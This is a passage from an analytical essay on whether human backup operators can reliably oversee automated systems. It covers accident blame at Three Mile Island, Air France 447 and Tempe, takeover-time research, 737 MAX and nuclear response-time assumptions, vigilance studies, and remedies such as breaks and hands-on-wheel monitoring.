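One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from misleading readings.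 Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. One pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered control. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish adds that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated planes. The certification rules also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can appear to have failed.

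Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. When software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame instead. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, almost two years after the first, investigators had already traced the fault. Elish is writing about public perception, not legal liability, although in Tempe the operator was also the only person prosecutors charged.

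Government policy can create the same problem in advance. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies describe. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, typically with worse results.

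Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms create a false sense of security. They make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift accountability to frontline staff. However, one evaluation he cites found that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of an algorithm's errors. Green wants an agency to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Like Koopman and Osyk, he puts the burden of proof on the organisation. His examples are mostly decisions that allow time for thought, so they provide little evidence about reaction speed, but they do suggest that a person with plenty of time can still fail to recognise a bad answer.

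Marc Green considers the NTSB's explanation of the Tempe crash, "automation complacency", circular because investigators infer the operator's complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. He thinks Rafaela Vasquez felt comfortable looking away from the road because Uber's test programme had given her 72 uneventful laps. He adds that if the probable cause is the event closest in time to the collision, then Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure qualify as much as the operator's lapse does.

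He cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations to show a wider bias. The stated cause was a human in 26 of them, but that figure cannot establish bias by itself, because people may have caused most of those accidents. He also claims that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". The NTSB's estimate of the time available to an attentive operator is strong evidence against that claim.

The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body, criticizes another NTSB report more moderately. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, died when his car hit a damaged crash barrier while Autopilot was steering. He had been playing a game on his phone, and the NTSB listed distraction as a probable cause. The institute's *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* argues that "distraction" implies a brief diversion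 from a main task, whereas this driver may have stopped attending to the road altogether. His familiarity with the car may have led him to trust it too much. The paper still calls his failure to act a key factor.

That combination is reasonable. An operator can deserve some of the blame even when the company finds it convenient to assign all of it, and Vasquez had broken a ban on phones. Who gets blamed is also a poor measure of how many failures operators catch, since a company may hold its operators responsible for every miss while they prevent hundreds of crashes. The criticism's claim about causes is more useful to a developer deciding whether to rely on a backup operator. If the company's choices produce most of the misses, punishing or replacing the operator will prevent few of them.

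### What the disagreement turns on

Some of this dispute concerns responsibility, which no experiment can settle. Much of the rest depends on five factual questions:

- How quickly do people take over, and how often is their first action the right one? Bainbridge rules out relying on people for failures that develop within a few seconds. Koopman and Osyk would allow it if the developer can show that operators respond in time.
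- Can anything keep a person watching effectively for hours? If breaks, a second operator and attention monitoring all fail, test drivers are a weak safeguard for any system that fails only occasionally.
- Do attentive operators understand the system well enough to recognise that it is wrong? Ben Green's evidence suggests that many do not, in which case cameras that track their eyes will miss part of the problem.
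- How much does the miss rate depend on the organisation? A large effect would support both those who think a careful company can rely on its operators and those who think a careless one should answer for their misses.
- In what share of its failures does the machine call for help in time, and how many needless calls does it make? Without both figures, a developer cannot know whether a person on call is an adequate substitute for one who watches.

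## How quickly and how well people take over

In experiments on automated driving, people needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take control after a critical event or a takeover request. This average comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. At Tempe, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds, so a person of average speed might or might not have acted in time.

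The studies tested many conditions and produced 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range reflects what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, people had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took 19.8 seconds.

### What makes a takeover faster or slower

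Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. Using a phone or other handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay with handheld devices therefore probably comes from putting the device down and returning the hands to the wheel. People took over 1.00 second faster the second time than the first. Age made no consistent difference, although some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70.

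People also took over more slowly when they had more time, with a large time budget adding 1.35 seconds compared with a small one. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern across 25 studies. With time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, people took over after an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position in the seat. A slow average may therefore mean that people were being careful, and is poor evidence of how fast they could have taken over.

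To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression model to all 520 averages. The model assigns a number to each condition, and the sum of these numbers is the natural logarithm of the predicted takeover time. Their baseline is an urgent takeover in a car at Level 3 or above. An audible alert sounds while the driver is doing a visual task without holding a device, and no other road users affect the response. Starting from the model's constant, the calculation adds or subtracts a term for the level of automation, the audible alert, the visual task and the urgency, in that order:

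1.0620 + 0.2850 − 0.2129 + 0.0975 − 0.4658 = 0.7658

Raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of 0.7658 gives 2.15 seconds. A handheld device adds 0.2310, which brings the sum to 0.9968 and the prediction to 2.71 seconds. If the driver holds no device but the situation is not urgent, the last term drops out, so the sum is 1.2316 and the prediction is 3.43 seconds.

Adding logarithms of times multiplies the times, so each condition changes the predicted takeover time by a percentage. A handheld device increases it by 26 per cent. That adds 0.56 seconds in the urgent case and 0.89 seconds in the non-urgent case, where the prediction rises from 3.43 to 4.32 seconds.

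| Change to the baseline | Multiplier | Predicted average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.15 |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| No visual task | 0.91 | 1.95 |
| Other road users affect the response | 1.20 | 2.58 |
| No audible alert | 1.24 | 2.66 |
| Handheld device | 1.26 | 2.71 |
| Low urgency | 1.59 | 3.43 |

The model's estimate for a handheld device is well below the 1.33 seconds from the direct comparisons. The two figures can differ because the direct comparisons use far fewer experiments, while the model uses all the data and adjusts for other conditions.

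The model can also give a rough takeover time for a test driver who is watching the road in a car that gives no warning. With Level 2 supervision, no alert, no other task and an urgent hazard, the sum is 1.0620 − 0.4658 = 0.5962, which corresponds to 1.8 seconds. But the evidence for this case is thin, because most of this research covers people who respond to a takeover request. Only 62 of the 520 averages come from Level 2 driving, and only 34 from takeovers without a request.

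### Why the averages mislead

Crashes come from the slowest responses, and an average gives little information about those. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures how much the 520 averages differ between experimental conditions, not how much individual people differ. Adding two standard deviations to the average therefore doesn't show that 5.6 seconds is enough for nearly everyone.

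Data on how much takeover times vary between people has to come from individual experiments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists results from three of them. In one condition, young drivers with no other task and little traffic around them took 2.58 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. Takeover times are typically skewed, with a few people taking much longer than the rest.

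If the times in that condition follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, about 8 per cent of drivers will miss a 4-second limit. More than a quarter will miss a 3-second limit, even though the average time is well below it. The real tail could be longer, since a simulator session of this kind is unlikely to include a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a safe time budget.

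Researchers left participants who never responded out of the average takeover times, because those people had no takeover time to record. If 18 of 20 drivers respond after an average of 2.5 seconds and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, the published average is 2.5 seconds, while the miss rate is at least 10 per cent. This omission may also partly explain the link between time budgets and takeover times, because a driver with 3 seconds until a collision cannot record a takeover time of 5 seconds.

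Participants also tended to know what was coming. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and practice alone makes a large difference. In the simulator experiment reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), each of the 57 drivers had a practice drive and then did nine takeovers. Every time, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the session began, and the driver had to change lanes to pass a collision ahead. A test driver, by contrast, may wait days for a dangerous failure and does not know what form it will take.

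Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. It is uncertain how this affects takeover speed, because people who know they cannot be hurt may feel less need to hurry, while people in an experiment may be unusually alert.

The closest available comparison comes from Favarò and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Liang and colleagues. They collected 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. People already watching the road may well be faster than people playing a game at a researcher's request. However, the data include only the occasions when somebody took over, so they cannot show how often an operator should have taken over but did not.

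### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate action. Many experiments record that action once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10 per cent of its travel. A driver who then brakes smoothly can therefore have the same takeover time as one who swerves into the next lane.

Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over far more often than how well. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. All reported takeover times, but only nine reported how close in time the car came to a collision, and only eight reported how often it crashed.

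More recent experiments suggest that speed and quality depend on different things. After each takeover, Liang, Kästle and colleagues asked drivers how well they had understood the situation and how demanding it had been. They used the answers and eye-tracking data to predict performance in 466 takeovers. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. These are correlations, and some may arise because performance affected the ratings, since a driver who has just avoided a crash easily may rate the task as easy. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a faster alert alone will produce a better manoeuvre.

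The type of hazard also affects how long drivers take to deal with it after their first action. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, put 38 drivers in a simulator and measured the time from the first control input until the car had stopped or passed the hazard. Drivers took longer, and varied more, when a pedestrian walked into the road than when a crashed vehicle blocked a lane, so an operator's record with stationary obstacles is weak evidence about pedestrians. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task had a smaller effect. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, who found clear delays from visual tasks and handheld devices but not from listening or thinking.

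A driver needs time to complete the manoeuvre as well as to begin it. Liang and colleagues call this extra time the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

One analysis took the time budgets that ten studies had recommended and subtracted the takeover times observed in those studies. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first action, less than a third of the average recommended budget of 8.65 seconds, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers nearly 290 metres in 8.65 seconds, so its sensors would have to recognise the problem from at least that far away.

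The six-second buffer is not a measured human requirement. In nine of the studies that Liang and colleagues list, researchers compared several time budgets, and in six of these they recommended the longest one they had tried. They might have recommended more time if they had tested longer budgets. The researchers also used different criteria, including collisions, efficiency and comfort. In one experiment that varied the buffer, drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate.

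Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and time each request accordingly. They suggest that takeovers get better as drivers get more warning and then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. No one has yet measured the shape of that curve.

Their proposal suits a car that can detect its limit approaching, such as the end of a mapped motorway. Soares and colleagues distinguish these known limits from malfunctions the designers did not foresee. A car cannot time a takeover request for a malfunction it has not detected, so the operator has only as much time as the situation leaves. A remote driver has less because the connection adds a delay.

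### Two ways of allowing for human response

Engineers who rely on a human backup must assume something about how that person will respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly when it assessed the flight controls of the 737 MAX airliner. Nuclear regulators generally expect designers to assume that operators will do nothing useful for quite some time.

The 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS, which moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it immediately. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes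 switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, that fault would also make the captain's control column shake and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore measured how pilots responded to one clear problem, not to several at once.

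False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian captain began to respond about three seconds after the first movement ended, and the crew appear to have switched off the motor soon afterwards. But the aircraft was still hard to hold level, and flight data suggest the motor was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

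A third crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched the stabiliser motor off. He switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew controlled the stabiliser manually for the rest of the flight and completed it.

None of the three crews behaved as Boeing had assumed. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The pilots in both accidents began countering the movements early on, but had more trouble working out, amid competing warnings, which procedure would end the problem. Measuring their reaction time, even accurately, would not have revealed this difficulty.

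The nuclear approach limits how much depends on the operator's first response. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to expect that a plant will need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a fault triggers its safety systems. Operators may act sooner if they see a need, but the designer is not allowed to count on this. Operators should also not be able to cancel a safety action that is working correctly.

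For example, suppose that an alarm tells the operators of a fault and that, by the designer's estimate, they will have understood it and planned a response after 12 minutes. The designer still cannot assume that they begin to act before minute 30. If the action takes 5 minutes, it ends at minute 35. A plant that can wait until minute 50 has a margin of 15 minutes. A plant that needs the action by minute 20 should have an automatic system for it. (These figures are invented, apart from the 30 minutes.)

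In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets out how to determine the minimum response times for operators after an automatic reactor shutdown. A safety analysis may count on an operator's action only if the action meets the standard's time requirements. The 1984 edition gave designers simple, deliberately cautious timing rules, according to the conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. Designers used these rules early in the design process to choose between a human response and an automatic one. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to calculate and validate the time a particular action requires.

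The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the standard to judge plants that wanted to replace automatic actions with human ones. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) cites a rule from the 1984 edition that operators may perform a safety action only if a single mistake in one step would not push the plant beyond its design requirements. The notice also describes a dispute over the Salem 2 reactor. Its owner had changed the procedure that operators follow after a small leak to switch the source of emergency cooling water, and assumed that they would have 11.3 minutes to do it. The NRC found too little empirical evidence that this was enough in the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the crew tests had left out the extra steps it would require, a gap much like the one in Boeing's simulator tests.

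The nuclear time limits are not based on good measurements either. ONR acknowledges that it did not derive its 30-minute limit from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It chose a cautious period because people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. In 1995, an advisory committee to the NRC opposed using the 1994 standard to settle the agency's review of operator response times because the standard's technical basis was not available for review.

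That review, described in the NRC's *Item B-17*, also started from assumed failure rates. In 1982, the agency's staff put them at once in 100 attempts for trained operators in the stressful period soon after a fault, once in 1,000 for operators later on, and once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The agency closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements, citing improvements in training and emergency procedures.

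Both approaches rely on assumptions, but the consequences of a wrong assumption differ. If nuclear operators could have responded in 10 minutes, the plant's owner has paid for some automation it did not need. If pilots do not respond as the manufacturer assumed, the aircraft may crash. A developer with little evidence about its operators therefore has good reason to risk underestimating them rather than overestimating them.

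A car can't wait 30 minutes for a person to act, but its developer can still avoid relying on one during the first few seconds of an emergency. Uber's software in Tempe instead held back emergency braking for one second, partly to give the operator a chance to take over.

ONR also describes when a faster human response is credible. A crane driver may be able to stop a load well within 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. These conditions mostly don't hold for a test driver in an automated car. The controls are within reach, but the car is driving, its failures may be new, and braking hard can be the wrong response if a lorry is close behind.

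### What would settle the question of speed

The most useful evidence would come from professional test operators during ordinary shifts, and it would have to start from the system's failures rather than a list of takeovers. For each dangerous failure, the developer would record when the first sign was visible, when the operator first acted, what they did and whether it removed the danger. The NTSB reconstructed most of this for the Tempe crash from sensor logs and cabin video, so a company that keeps such records could do the same for less serious events. Where an operator took over early, engineers could run the car's software on the recorded data to estimate whether the car would have recovered without help.

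The results should include the whole distribution of takeover times, with non-responses counted as misses, and should separate failures that came with an alert from those that came without one. Eye-tracking would help distinguish an operator who was looking away from one who saw the hazard but did not act.

Dangerous failures may be too rare to provide enough cases, so developers would also need to deliberately cause failures on closed courses. These should come without warning, after hours of uneventful driving. If each operator faced several in quick succession, practice would make the results look better than they should. The failures should vary and include the confusing side effects of real ones.

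The number of trials needed depends on how low a miss rate the developer wants to demonstrate. If operators miss 1 per cent of failures, the chance that they would catch all of 300 independent failures is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A developer therefore needs about 300 failures without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. If operators miss one, the required number rises to about 470. With 50 operators and one surprise failure each per month, 300 trials would take six months, and the software and the way it fails would probably change in that time.

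## Whether people can keep watching for rare failures

Takeover times come only from people who noticed that something was wrong. Whether a backup operator will notice a failure after hours without incident is a separate and older question. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His 1948 experiments began the systematic laboratory study of vigilance, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews.

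### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white dial. Shalev describes the set-up in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low, but people who took the break recovered fully.

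*Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the initial drop at about 10 per cent, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Most of the loss therefore happens within Bainbridge's half-hour limit, rather than after it.

The miss rate at the start of a session matters as much as its later rise, because even fresh observers miss many signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University in Canada, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, the miss rate rose from about 15 to 25 per cent. In the other two, it rose from around 30 per cent to nearly 50.

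These percentages do not apply to a test car. Laboratory signals are often faint and brief, and people detect a signal more reliably the longer it stays visible, up to about four seconds, so a pedestrian should be easier to spot than a skipped step. But people also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and Mackworth's signals came 36 times an hour, far more often than dangerous failures in a test car.

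Psychologists still disagree about why observers miss more signals as a watch goes on. In terms of signal detection theory, observers may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal, or they may demand more evidence before they respond. Many experiments support the second explanation. People who have seen few signals learn to expect few and let doubtful cases pass.

The 2025 review stresses that observers may also stop attending for part of the time. A developer might use the false-alarm rate to tell these lapses from a reluctance to respond, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves, one for signals and one for non-signals, with the same spread and averages two standard deviations apart. An observer who responds whenever the evidence passes the midpoint between the averages detects 84 per cent of signals and responds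 wrongly to 16 per cent of non-signals. If the observer's threshold rises by half a standard deviation, detections fall to 69 per cent and false alarms to 7 per cent. An observer who keeps the old threshold but daydreams for 18 per cent of the time also detects 69 per cent of signals, but false alarms fall only to 13 per cent.

For a test driver, a false alarm is a needless takeover. If needless takeovers fall much faster than correct ones, the driver has probably become reluctant to step in. If both fall at the same rate, the driver is more likely to be looking or thinking elsewhere. These problems need different remedies, because a camera that checks the driver's eyes does nothing about reluctance.

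### Watching a machine that usually works

Mackworth's participants had no machine to help them, but a backup operator watches one that is already doing the job and may reasonably conclude that it needs little help.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults on a simple computer flight simulation. Participants tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every 10 minutes. When the software missed a malfunction, the participant had 10 seconds to notice the drifting pointer and correct it. The software always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some participants and always caught nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every 10 minutes.

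People whose software kept changing in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the failures. Those whose software had constant reliability, whether higher or lower, caught far fewer. When the software stopped catching any failures in the last 20 minutes, the people used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in 40 people, with a large gap between the groups after about 20 minutes.

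The 1993 paper also reports that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the software was. They neglected the gauges when they had other work, and in the 1992 experiment the researchers had told participants to focus on that work, so some of what looks like complacency may be a sensible response to instructions. The neglect is still a warning to any company that gives its test drivers a second task, as Uber did in Tempe.

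Among people with consistent software, those who faced 12 failures an hour did about as well as those who faced 42, which is some evidence against the claim that supervision gets worse as a machine improves. But each group was small, and even 12 failures an hour is frequent for a test car, so supervision could still get much worse at far lower failure rates.

Updates change how often a learning system fails, but they may be too infrequent to help its supervisor keep watching for failures. In the experiment, the software with varying reliability changed every 10 minutes. A car that gets an update once a week behaves consistently for a whole shift, which resembles the condition in which people did badly.

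The closest driving equivalent to Mackworth's test is an experiment in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018). Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

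The decline is relative, so a driver who began by catching 90 per cent of hazards would end by catching 63 per cent. The miss rate would nearly quadruple, from 10 to 37 per cent. Participants also rated the watching as demanding and stressful, so developers should not treat an uneventful shift as rest.

### The objection that real work is different

R. R. Mackie, an early critic of this research, argued in 1987 that people in real jobs seldom sit and stare for long. Pilots answer the radio, and prison guards deal with prisoners who break the rules. If he was right, laboratory studies measure a decline that most watchers never experience.

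Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, examined this objection with 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. In a full-motion simulator, each pilot monitored while a colleague flew two arrivals and an approach, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. The monitoring pilot had to call out when the aircraft neared an assigned altitude.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot made every callout. But their performance did not decline significantly from the first callout of a flight to the third. This gives Mackie some support, because much of the decline usually seen in laboratories appears within 15 minutes, but it is weak evidence about shifts that last for hours.

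Other duties spared the pilots long stretches of staring but also caused many of the missed callouts. Pilots made 82 per cent of the callouts due when they were only monitoring, but only 42 per cent of those due when they were also talking or operating equipment.

The pilots' thoughts wandered as well. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight, and in 36 per cent of cases they were not. Their assigned roles seem to have contributed. With the autopilot at its highest setting, both pilots were in effect watching the automation, but the pilot in charge of flying reported stray thoughts 21 per cent of the time and the pilot assigned to monitor 41 per cent.

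Pilots were fairly good at choosing when to let their minds wander. During the approach, when air traffic control left gaps between instructions, 32 of their 38 reports of stray thoughts came while no callout was pending. During the arrivals, altitudes followed one another with few gaps, and more of the stray thoughts came at bad moments. An experienced watcher can therefore daydream with little risk if the work has a predictable rhythm. A learning system's failures have no such rhythm, so a test driver can't use experience or judgement to pick a safe time to stop paying attention.

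Pilots who forgot to call out an altitude beforehand might still have responded to a failure, such as the aircraft visibly descending through its assigned altitude. But they missed 25 per cent of callouts even though they knew what was coming and an experimenter was sitting behind them. That gives little reason to expect near-perfect monitoring of rare and unfamiliar events.

Some laboratory results also support the view that trained operators can cope. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in detection, though their overall detection was far from perfect. In a different experiment with three displays, the decline was worse than usual, so a busier scene does not reliably help. Training has a clearer effect. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people practised a detection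 task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the session. A test driver might get enough practice to detect brake lights or a drifting lane position automatically, but cannot practise detecting a new kind of software error.

Evidence from a real street suggests the opposite. In the Sydney study described earlier, Gerling Konrad and colleagues recorded seven people over 25 laps and observed that attention gradually fell as they got used to the technology. Their algorithm put 10 of the 25 laps in a low-attention group, but it was designed to divide the laps into two groups, so that number does not show how many laps were dangerous. The decline with familiarity is more informative, although seven people are too few to estimate its size. It suggests that a test driver's attention may fade from one lap or day to the next as well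 as within a shift, and a night's rest would not reverse that loss.

The experiments support limiting an operator's other tasks more strongly than limiting their hours. In Parasuraman's simulator, people did well when watching was their only task and failures were frequent. When they had something else to do, they missed many failures within minutes. A developer can act on this immediately by taking logging, messages and route planning away from the person who watches the road. Failures would still be hard to watch for because they are rare, and each successful update makes them rarer.

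### What happens as the system improves

Koopman and Osyk warn that supervision may degrade as automation matures. If so, improving a car can make it more dangerous for a time. The table shows the effect on a whole test programme, using invented figures for one car at three stages of development.

| Failures per hour | Miss rate | Uncaught failures per hour | Hours of testing | Uncaught failures in total |
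|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 | 10,000 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 0.008 | 100,000 | 800 |

Uncaught failures rise from 0.05 to 0.08 an hour at the second stage, then fall to 0.008 at the third. To keep the car as safe as it was at the start, the company would need to keep the second-stage miss rate at or below 50 per cent.

A developer who could go straight from the first stage to the third would avoid the problem, but software usually improves in smaller steps.

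Companies tend to expand testing as their software improves, because a better car is easier to put on the road and rarer failures take longer to find. In this example, the last two columns show that the programme produces as many uncaught failures at the third stage as at the second, even though the car is ten times safer per hour.

The operator also catches fewer failures, from 0.95 an hour at the first stage to 0.002 an hour, or one in 500 hours, at the third. Removing the operator at that point would raise uncaught failures only from 0.008 to 0.01 an hour. The company may still want that protection, but it can no longer present the operator as the main reason testing is safe.

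The vigilance experiments support some rise in the miss rate, since people detect rare signals less well than frequent ones. But they do not show how large the rise would be for cars, where hours or days pass between failures, so the jump from 5 to 80 per cent is not a forecast. If the miss rate rose only from 5 to 15 per cent between the first two stages, uncaught failures would fall from 0.05 to 0.015 an hour, and the warning would be much weaker.

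### Breaks, reminders and cameras

Breaks have the best laboratory support of any remedy. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance fully, but shorter breaks can also work. The 2025 review describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which participants watched a similar dial and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

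By this standard, the limits Uber introduced after the Tempe crash were generous. An operator could drive for two hours before a break, but in most laboratory tasks the decline is complete within half an hour. Having two operators swap seats every half hour would fit the experimental results better. Breaks can at best return people to their starting level, however, and at that level people in the three laboratories above already missed between 15 and 33 per cent of signals.

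Handing some of the work back to the operator is another kind of interruption. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift, mainly to preserve skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that it can also help people monitor. When a task switched between person and machine during the session, people monitored the automation better, whether the switches followed a model or depended on the operator's performance. A test driver could take the wheel for ten minutes in every hour and lose little more than some test mileage.

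Telling people to stay alert helps less. Mackworth told some participants to expect more signals at a particular time, and it made no difference. Others, who were waiting for a telephone call during the test, did worse than usual overall but improved sharply when the call came and a voice encouraged them to try harder. The 2025 review attributes such gains to the interruption, since urging people to pay attention had no effect. It also lists performance feedback as effective. A supervisor's talk at the start of a shift is therefore unlikely to keep a driver alert two hours later, but a call during the shift, or a report of what the driver has just missed, might.

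A camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away can interrupt at the right moment. It would have caught the Tempe operator's long downward glances, but it measures only the direction of the eyes or head. When Casner and Schooler's pilots had nothing to do but monitor, their minds wandered 43 per cent of the time, and many of them were presumably facing their instruments. Azimi and colleagues note that heart rate, skin conductance and similar signals can reveal a change in readiness even when outward behaviour stays the same. Sensors for these signals might eventually detect a wandering mind, but so far they measure workload or stress rather than missed failures.

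*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator study at Delft University of Technology that included monitoring drivers' hands. Each of the 91 students took a simulated drive of less than three minutes. A laptop beside the simulator displayed numbers that they had to remember and enter, which gave everyone a reason to look away. In two of the seven groups, the car drove itself while the participants supervised. The car failed to detect a fallen tree after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and gave no warning of either.

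Ten of the 13 people whose hands were off the wheel did not respond to the tree. Only two of the 13 who kept one hand on the wheel did not respond, even though the eye tracker classed them as distracted for almost as much of the drive as the hands-off group. Only two people in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle, probably because everyone had just learned that the car could fail.

Cabrall and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel reminds people that they are responsible for driving. Their measure may exaggerate the benefit of holding the wheel, because they checked the steering and brake records for human input before the car reached the tree, and a resting hand may move the wheel slightly without any intention to steer. A stricter test would count how many people in each group avoided the tree.

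### Seeded failures

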